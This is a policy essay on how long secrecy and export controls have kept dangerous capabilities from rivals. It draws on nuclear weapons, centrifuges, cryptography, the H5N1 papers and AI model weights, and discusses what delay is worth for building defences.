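# How long restrictions on dangerous capabilities last, and how to plan for their end

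## What it means for a restriction to hold

Governments and companies have often tried to keep dangerous capabilities to themselves. A government can classify research or impose export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or information abroad. A company can decline to sell or publish what it has made, as the AI developer Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Each of these is a *restriction*, a deliberate limit on who can get a capability. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from its first holder to others, by any route.

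Someone then has to estimate how long the restriction will keep the capability from others, and decide what to do before it spreads. Past cases can help, since some restrictions lasted months and others decades. But comparing them requires measuring every case the same way, with agreement on what the restriction covered, whom it had to stop, and on which days the count begins and ends.

### Four layers of a capability

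An actor may need four things to use a capability. The first is the idea, which means knowing that the capability is possible and roughly what principle it works on. The second is the detailed design, meaning the drawings, formulas, specifications or code. The third is the know-how to make the design work. Much of this is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice or from a practitioner and which documents do not convey. The fourth is the materials and machines. A required material, machine or supplier that few parties control is called a *choke point*.

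Export law draws similar lines, controlling designs more tightly than ideas. US rules count blueprints, formulae and engineering specifications as "technology", according to *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's export-control agency, DTSA. The European Union's 2021 guidance for research organisations distinguishes between tangible goods, technical data and technical assistance, and exempts basic scientific research. Its example is maraging steel, an alloy on the control list. A researcher may describe the steel, or survey the published ways of making it, without a licence. An unpublished process for making steel of the listed grade needs a licence unless it counts as basic science.

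Publishing a design may not be enough to give anyone else the capability. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it. There was no choke point. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, most of it for mirrors and instruments, and anybody who had built the simpler model could build another in a few days. Once the secrecy ended, the inventors published papers and received visitors from all over the world. Yet Collins met nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or hired someone from one. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy, could not get it to work, and gave up.

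Part of the trouble was that the people with working lasers did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make, while an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

This evidence covers one device and about a dozen laboratories, at a time when the technique was new. Collins already saw the gap closing, because a later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though the laboratory that tried to follow it telephoned the authors first. The gap can last much longer. Physicists in Moscow measured how long a sapphire crystal goes on vibrating, and Western groups could not repeat the result for about twenty years, until 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust,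 and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), written for the Pentagon by a task force of officials and executives, took much the same view of where the value lies. The task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. It wanted controls to concentrate on design and manufacturing know-how, because the sale of a finished product seldom teaches the buyer how to make it. It also wanted to control choke points in production, which it called "keystone" equipment. These are machines that complete a production line, especially one where everything else is general-purpose.

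*The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reviewed past cases of weapons spreading. Technical data often had limited effect without know-how, and both had less effect without the physical goods. Soviet scientists, for instance, still needed four years to explode an atomic bomb after the spy Klaus Fuchs gave them a detailed description of the American one. Bromley and Maletta conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge may slow a determined state without stopping it, since with money and time it will work out the missing skill itself. If so, an actor gains the capability when it obtains the last of these layers, and restricting any of the others adds little to the delay.

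### Starting and stopping the clock

The *duration* of a restriction is the time from the first demonstration of a capability to the day a named class of actor can use the capability despite the restriction. Both the start and end dates need to be defined carefully.

The first demonstration is the first time somebody shows that the capability works, even if only a few colleagues are watching. Sometimes the day the holder begins to use the capability internally, or the day the holder announces it, is a more useful starting point or the only one on record. The choice can greatly change how long a restriction appears to have lasted. The Canadian laboratory first ran its laser early in 1968, kept it secret for two years, and announced it in January 1970. In the summer of 1971, more than three years after the first demonstration and eighteen months after the announcement, Collins found seven British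 laboratories that had built or were building one. The longer figure measures how far ahead the holder was, while the shorter one is closer to how long outsiders needed once they knew that such a laser could be built.

For AI, measurements usually start at public release, because outsiders can see that date. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, pairs models that anyone may download with closed models of similar hacking skill and counts the months between their release dates. This count leaves out any time the developer used the closed model in-house before release, so the true head start may be longer.

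A restriction holds against an actor until that actor can use the capability. It still holds if the actor has only a published paper, or has built a laser that will not fire. Four classes of actor cover most cases: a rival state, a rival company, a criminal group and a lone individual. A state can pay for spies and for years of trial and error. A company may have the skilled staff but a smaller budget and less patience, and a lone individual usually has to wait until the capability is cheap and easy to use. The same restriction can therefore last for different lengths of time against different actors, so any statement of how long it lasted needs to specify the actor.

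Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give this staggering a simple mathematical form for the training of AI models. The performance *p* that an actor can reach depends on how much money *i* it spends on computing:

*p* = *f*(*i*)

The function *f* rises over time because chips get cheaper and training methods need less computation. Suppose a dangerous capability needs performance *p\**. An actor with a fixed budget *i* gets there on the first date when *f*(*i*) reaches *p\**, and that date comes sooner the larger the budget. Pilz and colleagues call the resulting growth in the number of actors who can reach a given performance the *access effect*. For example, the price of training a program to classify the photographs in a standard test set with 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. This model treats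 computing power as the main determinant of what an AI system can do, but Pilz and colleagues point out that training a large system also takes talented engineers, who are a separate layer of know-how.

The same rise in *f* also increases what the biggest spender can achieve, so a leader may stay ahead even as its earlier capabilities spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner separates two aims. A government may want to track or limit whoever has the most advanced models, which it can do by watching the few very large computing clusters. Or it may want to prevent anyone from obtaining a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. The second aim gets harder every year because the price of a fixed ability falls. Duration here always refers to a fixed ability.

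### Broken, overtaken or repealed

How a restriction ends matters. Sometimes a spy, thief, smuggler or careless insider *breaks* it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Meta offered its language model Llama to researchers on request in 2023, and that within a week somebody had put it online for anyone to download. The restriction kept the model from a lone individual with a suitable computer for about seven days.

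A restriction can also become pointless without being breached, through *independent rediscovery*, when another group reaches the same result without a leak from the first. OpenAI kept its 2020 language model GPT-3 behind its own interface, but Bernardi and colleagues cite a count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, that took more computing power to train than GPT-3 did. Computing power is a rough proxy for ability, and some of those developers surely learned from OpenAI's published papers, but none of them needed a stolen copy of GPT-3. Export control has a similar concept called *foreign availability*, where a buyer can get the controlled item from a supplier the control doesn't cover.

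A restriction can also end because its holder *repeals* it, as the Canadian laboratory did when it announced its laser. A repeal shows only that the secret could have lasted at least that long. Collins notes that a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind on the second, more complicated version of the laser, while the simpler version seems not to have occurred to either of them. If the Canadian laboratory had stayed silent after 1970, the simpler version would probably have remained secret for longer than the more complicated one.

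The distinction matters because better guards and stricter vetting make a break less likely but do nothing to slow a competent rival working on the same problem.

### Why nobody can recall a copied model

The Meta leak consisted of *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. People can use a *closed model* only through its developer, who keeps the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model*.

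A developer that keeps the weights can monitor for misuse, ban users, fix failed safeguards, or withdraw the model. AISI points out that an open release permanently removes those options. Users can strip out the safeguards, share copies, and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. Open weights also have advantages, such as privacy for the user and independence from the supplier, but these come with the developer's loss of control.

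Older controls could still have an effect after they failed, because a smuggled machine needs spare parts and servicing that its new owner may not be able to get. Software needs neither, and copying it leaves the original in place, so the developer cannot find out how many copies exist. Officials noticed this difference long before AI. In 1976 the Defense Science Board called the release of know-how irreversible, and according to the European Union's guidance, goods may be exported temporarily but an export of technology is final.

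Someone who obtains a model's weights has more than a blueprint. Training a powerful model takes a great deal of tacit knowledge, but people who lack it may still be able to use the finished file. Of the four layers, only the machines remain an obstacle, and Toner writes that tasks often move from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end gaming chip in only a couple of years.

### What delay is worth

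Toner's term *adaptation buffer* means the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During that time defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, and can build defences against it.

Toner thinks that keeping a fixed AI capability from everyone indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive surveillance of more and more people, and would eventually fail anyway. But Toner supports modest measures that delay its spread, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a while.

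Nonproliferation policy offers some precedent for valuing delay in this way. In *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a report commissioned by the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that export controls cannot completely block the spread of weapons of mass destruction but can "buy valuable time". Refusals to sell technology probably slowed the nuclear programmes of Argentina and Brazil until both countries were ready to accept international limits. Without controls, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The office conceded that the delay was probably impossible to measure. Its benefit is easier to see in Argentina and Brazil, where the governments changed their policy before the programmes finished.

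With AI, the extra time is for building defences, and it may be too short. Toner acknowledges that new techniques could suddenly make publicly available models much better at hacking, or that the operators of power and water systems could be very slow to change how they protect them.

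## How long secret ideas stayed secret

When a government classifies a discovery, it restricts the idea and the design, the two layers of a capability that people can memorize or write down. Such secrets have lasted from six months to twenty-seven years. For a weapon, that period ends when a rival tests one. For a mathematical method or a piece of research, it ends when outsiders have it, since they can usually use it soon afterwards.

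### The atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years and six weeks.

The basic idea of an atomic bomb was never secret. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that scientists around the world knew before the war that such a bomb was theoretically possible, and that Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all started programmes. The Americans could hide only whether a bomb worked in practice and how to make one. Secrecy could also suggest that a programme existed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, took this as a sign of a weapons programme, and wrote to Stalin about it.

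The attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed that an atomic bomb worked. Six days later, the US government published an official history of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. The physicist Henry Smyth had written it partly to tell the project's scientists what they could now discuss in public. The Smyth Report explained the physics and described the main ways of producing the explosive material, including which had succeeded, so a country starting late could learn which expensive methods were worth pursuing. It left out the more difficult parts of the bomb's design. Soviet publishers printed about 30,000 copies of a translation.

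Spies supplied much of what Smyth left out. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviets a description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of that design. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Two facts support this modest figure. Soviet designers had a lighter, more powerful bomb of their own, which they tested in 1951, and the plutonium for the first test was ready only in the summer of 1949, so finishing the design sooner would not have brought the test forward.

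American officials' forecasts of how soon another country could build an atomic bomb varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised in September 1944 that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need about twenty, largely because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at the middle of 1950 and the most probable at the middle of 1953.

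Bush and Conant made the most accurate forecast by asking what competent physicists could do once they had the money. Groves based his forecast on a single choke point, which he misjudged.

### The hydrogen bomb, for rivals and for readers

Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the principle of the modern two-stage hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos early in 1951. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union exploded a weaker device of a different type in August 1953, and its first two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955, three years and three weeks after the American test.

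Espionage explains less of this interval. British police arrested Fuchs in February 1950, a year before Teller and Ulam had their idea. In 1948 he had passed on papers about earlier American hydrogen bomb research, and historians still argue over whether those held a useful hint. The physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that several Soviet theorists arrived at the principle at about the same time, in 1954. But by then they knew from an enormous American explosion that there was something to find.

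The same principle stayed out of print for nearly twenty-seven years after the first test. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland, who had pieced the principle together from unclassified reading, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government sued, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred publication. During the case, it came out that Los Alamos had declassified weapons reports by mistake and for a time kept them on the open shelves of its library. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, with much the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine ran Morland's article in November.

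By that time Britain, China and France had also tested hydrogen bombs. The restriction had therefore failed against every state that had made a serious effort, though it still held against ordinary readers, most of whom had never tried to get round it. The twenty-seven years of secrecy are weak evidence of how hard the principle was to find, since Morland worked it out in months.

### Three physicists and a library

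The US government had already tested how much the secrecy of the bomb's design was worth. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, hired young physicists to design one without access to secrets. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown "Nth country" that officials worried might get the bomb next. It ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

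The small team began with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had both just finished their doctorates, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for another job at the laboratory in 1966. They could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's facial expression might have revealed that they were on the right track.

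The laboratory had expected the job to take a year. The physicists made it harder by choosing a plutonium bomb over the simpler uranium type used at Hiroshima. They said they could have finished a uranium bomb much sooner. They had a first complete design at the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966. In April 1967 they submitted the design to a "hypothetical test", in which weapons experts judged what it would have done. The work had taken about three person-years. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

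Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden attributed part of their success to "the advantages of knowing that a bomb could be built" and to two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. Their predecessors at Los Alamos included some of the best physicists alive, but had not been sure that a bomb was possible.

This evidence has several limits. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since the laboratory hired selectively and these three were in the top quartile of American doctorates in physics. They worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report has an appendix on "possible security leaks" that they came across there and in print. Nobody built the bomb, so the experts' verdict is the only evidence that it would have worked. The team also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. Still, if three newcomers could produce a design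 in three years, secrecy about the design of a first atomic bomb cannot have delayed a determined state much by the mid-1960s. The state would still have needed to produce plutonium, and the report put the cost of the plant at $60 million, with several hundred staff to run it.

Sixty years later, the Department of Energy still withholds the list of unclassified publications that the three men used. An ordinary research library would have these publications, but which ones matter is still secret.

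### Two secrets in cryptography

During the 1970s, two groups of government cryptographers and their contractors kept mathematical secrets that needed no factory. One secret lasted about seven years and the other sixteen.

Before *public-key cryptography*, two people who wanted to write to each other in cipher first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to deliver. Public-key cryptography makes that delivery unnecessary because each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a different key private for decrypting. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, set out the idea in an internal report in January 1970, but could not find mathematics that would make it work. His colleagues looked for three years without success. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, heard about the problem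 and solved it, by his own account, in about half an hour, using number theory, which he had studied.

GCHQ told nobody outside the intelligence world. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the same idea. Ralph Merkle had been working towards it separately as a student at Berkeley. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, announced essentially Cocks's method, now known as RSA. GCHQ's idea had stayed secret for nearly seven years, and its working method for less than four. None of these researchers knew about the British work, which GCHQ made public only in December 1997.

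*Differential cryptanalysis* is a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences affect the output, which can reveal the key. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American civilian cipher of the period. Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, disclosed in 1994 that the team had known of the attack in 1974. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, also knew of it then. IBM built DES to resist the attack and, after talking to the agency, kept its design reasons secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, and that small changes to the cipher's tables made it much weaker.

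Both secrets were pure mathematics from the same decade and the same field, and few people knew either of them. They lasted for different lengths of time mostly because of what outsiders were working on. People building computer networks could see that delivering keys would be a problem, and at least two groups were looking for a solution. Hardly anybody outside government was attacking modern ciphers in 1974, and those who did so later had no reason to suspect that a general method existed. The DES tables were public from the start and had been shaped by the secret attack, but only readers who already knew about the attack could see its influence.

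IBM also used its sixteen years of secrecy to strengthen DES before outsiders could attack it in this way, so the disclosure did little harm to the people who relied on it.

### Redacted papers and secret patents

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread between mammals. In December a committee that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods. The committee could not enforce this, but the journals held the papers back while the debate continued.

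Officials then could not work out how to get the full text to the health agencies and scientists who needed it while keeping it from everyone else. Reviewers and colleagues had already seen the manuscripts, and Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in September. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the committee looked at revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, ending an attempt at restriction that had lasted six months.

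Secrecy can work better when it starts before anyone has circulated the work. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, which stopped the inventors from disclosing their inventions or applying for patents abroad. Most of the applications were in advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. Daniel Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023) concludes that the orders did seem to keep sensitive technology out of public view.

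The secrecy orders led firms to move their patenting away from the affected fields, and this effect lasted until at least 1960, some fifteen years after the orders ended. The orders also held back commercial use of the inventions and later work building on them. Gross's evidence covers only what the American public could see, so it cannot show whether German or Soviet engineers made the same inventions on their own. Because the orders ended by repeal, their length is only a minimum estimate of how long the secrecy could have lasted.

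### Why some lasted longer

| Secret | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 | 4 years | Soviet programme, helped by spies |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | Soviet test, November 1955 | 3 years | Mostly rediscovery |
| Principle of the hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | In print, September 1979 | 27 years | Outsiders working from open sources |
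| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | In print, November 1976 | 7 years | Rediscovery |
| GCHQ's working public-key method | November 1973 | Announced at MIT, 1977 | Under 4 years | Rediscovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | In print, 1990 | 16 years | Rediscovery |
| Methods in the H5N1 papers | December 2011 | In print, June 2012 | 6 months | Repeal |
| Wartime patents | From 1940 | End of the war | Up to about 5 years | Repeal |

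How long the ideas in this table stayed secret depended more on the number of able groups working on the same problem than on anything else. The Soviet Union put a large part of its scientific talent into nuclear weapons and caught up twice, each time within about four years. The differential attack stayed secret four times as long, with almost nobody looking for it. The number of groups also explains why the table gives two such different durations for the principle of the hydrogen bomb.

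Learning that something is possible helps outsiders more in some cases than in others. It helped the Livermore physicists, who knew they were not wasting their time. It was not enough at GCHQ, where capable people with Ellis's report spent three years without finding a method. Then the right specialist found one in half an hour. So an announcement that something can be done shortens the search most when many kinds of experts hear it.

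A secret is likely to leak faster when more people hold it, and the atomic bomb fits that pattern. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and historians have identified at least four Soviet sources at Los Alamos alone. Small groups held the cryptographic secrets, which did not leak as far as anyone knows. But keeping the groups small did not prevent rediscovery, and GCHQ's secret lasted nearly seven years before others found the same idea independently.

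Prior publicity makes an idea harder to keep secret. By the time officials tried to restrict the flu papers and the weapons reports, reviewers already had the papers and a library had put the reports on its shelves, so an unknown number of people might have copied them.

The table includes only secrets that were eventually rediscovered or released, so it may understate how long secrecy lasts.

### Spies against rediscovery

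People often remember the Soviet bomb as a theft, and it is the best evidence for the view that spies are the main danger to a secret. Stalin's scientists had a detailed design almost as soon as the Americans did, copied it, and tested it years before the CIA expected.

Holloway estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by only one or two years, when it would otherwise have taken five or six. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and came home knowing a great deal, but a 1946 law ended American cooperation and Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952. Their knowledge did not produce a bomb quickly without a large programme to use it. According to the National Security Archive, when Frank presented the Livermore results to officials, he said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder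 to transfer.

In the other cases in the table, rediscovery mattered more than spying. Both cryptographic secrets were rediscovered without any known help from a leak, and rediscovery probably accounts for most of the Soviet two-stage bomb. These cases are few, however, and successful espionage tends to stay hidden. Geoffrey Prime, a linguist at GCHQ, spied for the Soviet Union for most of the years that the agency kept public-key cryptography secret. There is no public evidence that he passed it on, but Moscow may have learned the secret sooner than the public, which took the seven years given in the table.

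Better guards could have bought the Americans perhaps two more years in the 1940s, and GCHQ nothing.

### Rediscovery by AI systems

AI changes the number of groups able to discover a secret idea independently, which matters if secrecy depends so much on that number. A group used to need the right specialists, as GCHQ needed Cocks. In October 2026, two companies with strong enough models reached the same major result in theoretical computer science within days of each other.

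The result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form can be made true. Since 1999 computer scientists had worked with the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which holds that, for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*) on formulas with *n* variables. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI announced an algorithm whose exponent grows only like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). Divided by *n*, this exponent approaches zero as *n* grows, so no such constant *c* exists and the hypothesis is false. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Within days the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof.

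Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, reports that the two companies' models reached the result independently, which publication dates alone could not show. O'Donnell and Kintali started from a finished proof, so their speed shows how fast a published result spreads, not how fast it can be rediscovered.

It happened again a month later, on 23 November, when Anthropic released a proof of the VP≠VNP conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released one later the same day (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The conjecture says that a certain function of an *n* × *n* table of numbers, the permanent, takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications to compute. Anthropic proved that this number must grow at least as fast as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)), and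 OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, exp(Ω(log^(5/4) *n*)). The different bounds suggest that the proofs took different routes. The science reporter 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the releases were about four hours apart and that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

These coincidences probably exaggerate how fast rediscovery has become. Both problems were famous, and a company that hears of a rival's success has a strong reason to publish what it already has, which pulls the release dates together. Coincidences are also more likely to be noticed than discoveries that only one company made, and the two companies are not a random sample of the world's research groups. But rediscovery does seem to have become somewhat faster. It took three years for a specialist in the right field to join GCHQ, whereas a model trained on most of published mathematics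 already has some of the knowledge of every such specialist.

In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the US government. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are now hurrying to move to those standards. They are still restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

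In July, by contrast, Anthropic had openly published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), whereas the December weaknesses do concern cryptography in use.

The older cases suggest that this secret will be hard to keep. Two groups have already found it independently, and everyone now knows that there is something to find, though not where to look. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards, or said whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. This lack of detail should slow a rival searching the whole field by hand, but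 it may be much less of an obstacle to one that can use a model to examine every widely used algorithm at once.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She does support care over when to disclose them. The companies cite her in their statement and add that laboratories outside America also do research. They have an interest in that argument because some people want to restrict their work on cryptography, but GCHQ's experience supports it.

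Such a secret can now also get out through the model that found it. Cocks's notes would have given a thief in 1973 one method, but someone who steals the model may be able to have it find these weaknesses again, along with others that nobody has looked for yet. A customer could try the same thing through the commercial product. Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop both their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those measures do not bind other developers, so the secret will probably last about as long as it takes one of them to build a comparable model and use it to search for the weaknesses.

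## Why nuclear and biological weapons spread more slowly than the knowledge

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Secrecy cannot explain why there are so few, because the basic physics has been in print since 1945, and in the 1960s physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a plausible bomb from open sources. Perhaps the materials are too scarce, or the work takes skills that nobody can learn from a document, or most governments do not want a bomb. Biological weapons are a useful comparison because they require no scarce material, yet many of their makers have still had poor results.

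### Fissile material and the centrifuge

A nuclear bomb needs *fissile material*, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither can be mined. Reactors make plutonium. Enriching uranium means separating out the lighter atoms of uranium-235, which make up less than one per cent of the natural metal and behave almost exactly like the rest. During the Second World War, producing fissile material was a far bigger job than designing the bomb. The Los Alamos laboratory ended up with about 3,000 technical staff, while 45,000 people built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, according to a 1995 study by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Plants on that scale were expensive and hard to hide, which made fissile material the natural choke point.

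The gas centrifuge weakened one barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, the difficulty of enriching uranium. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, separating them from the lighter ones. The Manhattan Project tried the method but gave it up because the machines kept breaking down. In the Soviet Union, captured scientists including the Austrian Gernot Zippe found a simpler design that ran reliably. Zippe was released and returned to the West in the 1950s. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, recruited him to rebuild the machine from memory at the University of Virginia.

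*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) recounts from declassified records how the occupation authorities in West Germany stopped a firm from selling three small centrifuges to Brazil in 1954. In February 1960 the contractor Union Carbide warned that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. The United States then persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research, which the Germans and Dutch had until then done openly. John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that secrecy would work but thought it worth trying. British experts pointed out that enough was already public for somebody to build an inefficient centrifuge that would still produce bomb material.

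In 1964, Union Carbide estimated that an advanced industrial country would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant unaided, but five if it had some knowledge of American work. For a country with limited industry, the figures were about nine years and seven. By these estimates, secrecy added two or three years. The company may have overestimated these times. Its own team of at most fifteen people, drawing on the Soviet design, made all the components and ran a set of linked centrifuges in only fifteen months, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). But the team worked inside a very well-equipped American firm and did not build a full plant.

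The agreement kept the number of people who knew the details small. Burr reports that at the end of 1966 only 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons information. The leak came from the Netherlands, where Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a laboratory under contract to Urenco, the joint British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He took the designs home in the mid-1970s, about fifteen years after the four governments had agreed to protect them.

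Pakistan needed equipment as well as designs to build a plant. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* describes how the country sent agents to its embassies to buy equipment. Many of the parts it ordered also had ordinary industrial uses. Khan's organisation later supplied other countries, including Iran.

Exporting countries tightened controls on suppliers in the same years, after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. They drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under international inspection, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on guidelines for the most sensitive exports. These rules made Khan's purchases slower and more expensive but did not stop them.

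### Kemp's count

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, doubts that such controls can still work. In *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Milan (2025) quotes Kemp on how much easier enrichment became. Early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that produced enough uranium for one bomb a year. In 2014, such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

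*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies. It concludes that nearly any state could make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported that fourteen countries had obtained centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". The blog post *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) quotes an earlier figure from Kemp of at least twenty countries that had "built or acquired" the technology. The fourteen are better evidence against supply controls, because the earlier figure does not distinguish countries that developed the centrifuge themselves from those that bought or stole it.

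In an MIT News interview, *3 Questions*, Kemp said that ordinary manufacturing tools became good enough in the 1970s and 1980s to make centrifuges. Secrecy and export controls had been designed for a time when such tools were rare. Kemp would now put more effort into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as threats from their neighbours or a wish for status.

The finding is about centrifuges, but to build a bomb, a state needs many of them running together for a long time, and then a weapon to put the uranium in. Kemp also acknowledges that some states cannot manage a research programme at all. The clearest example is Libya, which bought centrifuge equipment and designs from Khan's network but never got a plant running. Controls are probably most effective against badly organised governments like Libya's, which cannot make the parts that suppliers refuse to sell them.

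### States that could build a bomb and did not

Many of the countries on Kemp's list, such as Sweden and Italy, developed centrifuges but never built a weapon. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, argues in *Asterisk* that the number of nuclear states has stayed at nine mainly because other governments decided that the disadvantages of having a bomb outweighed the benefits.

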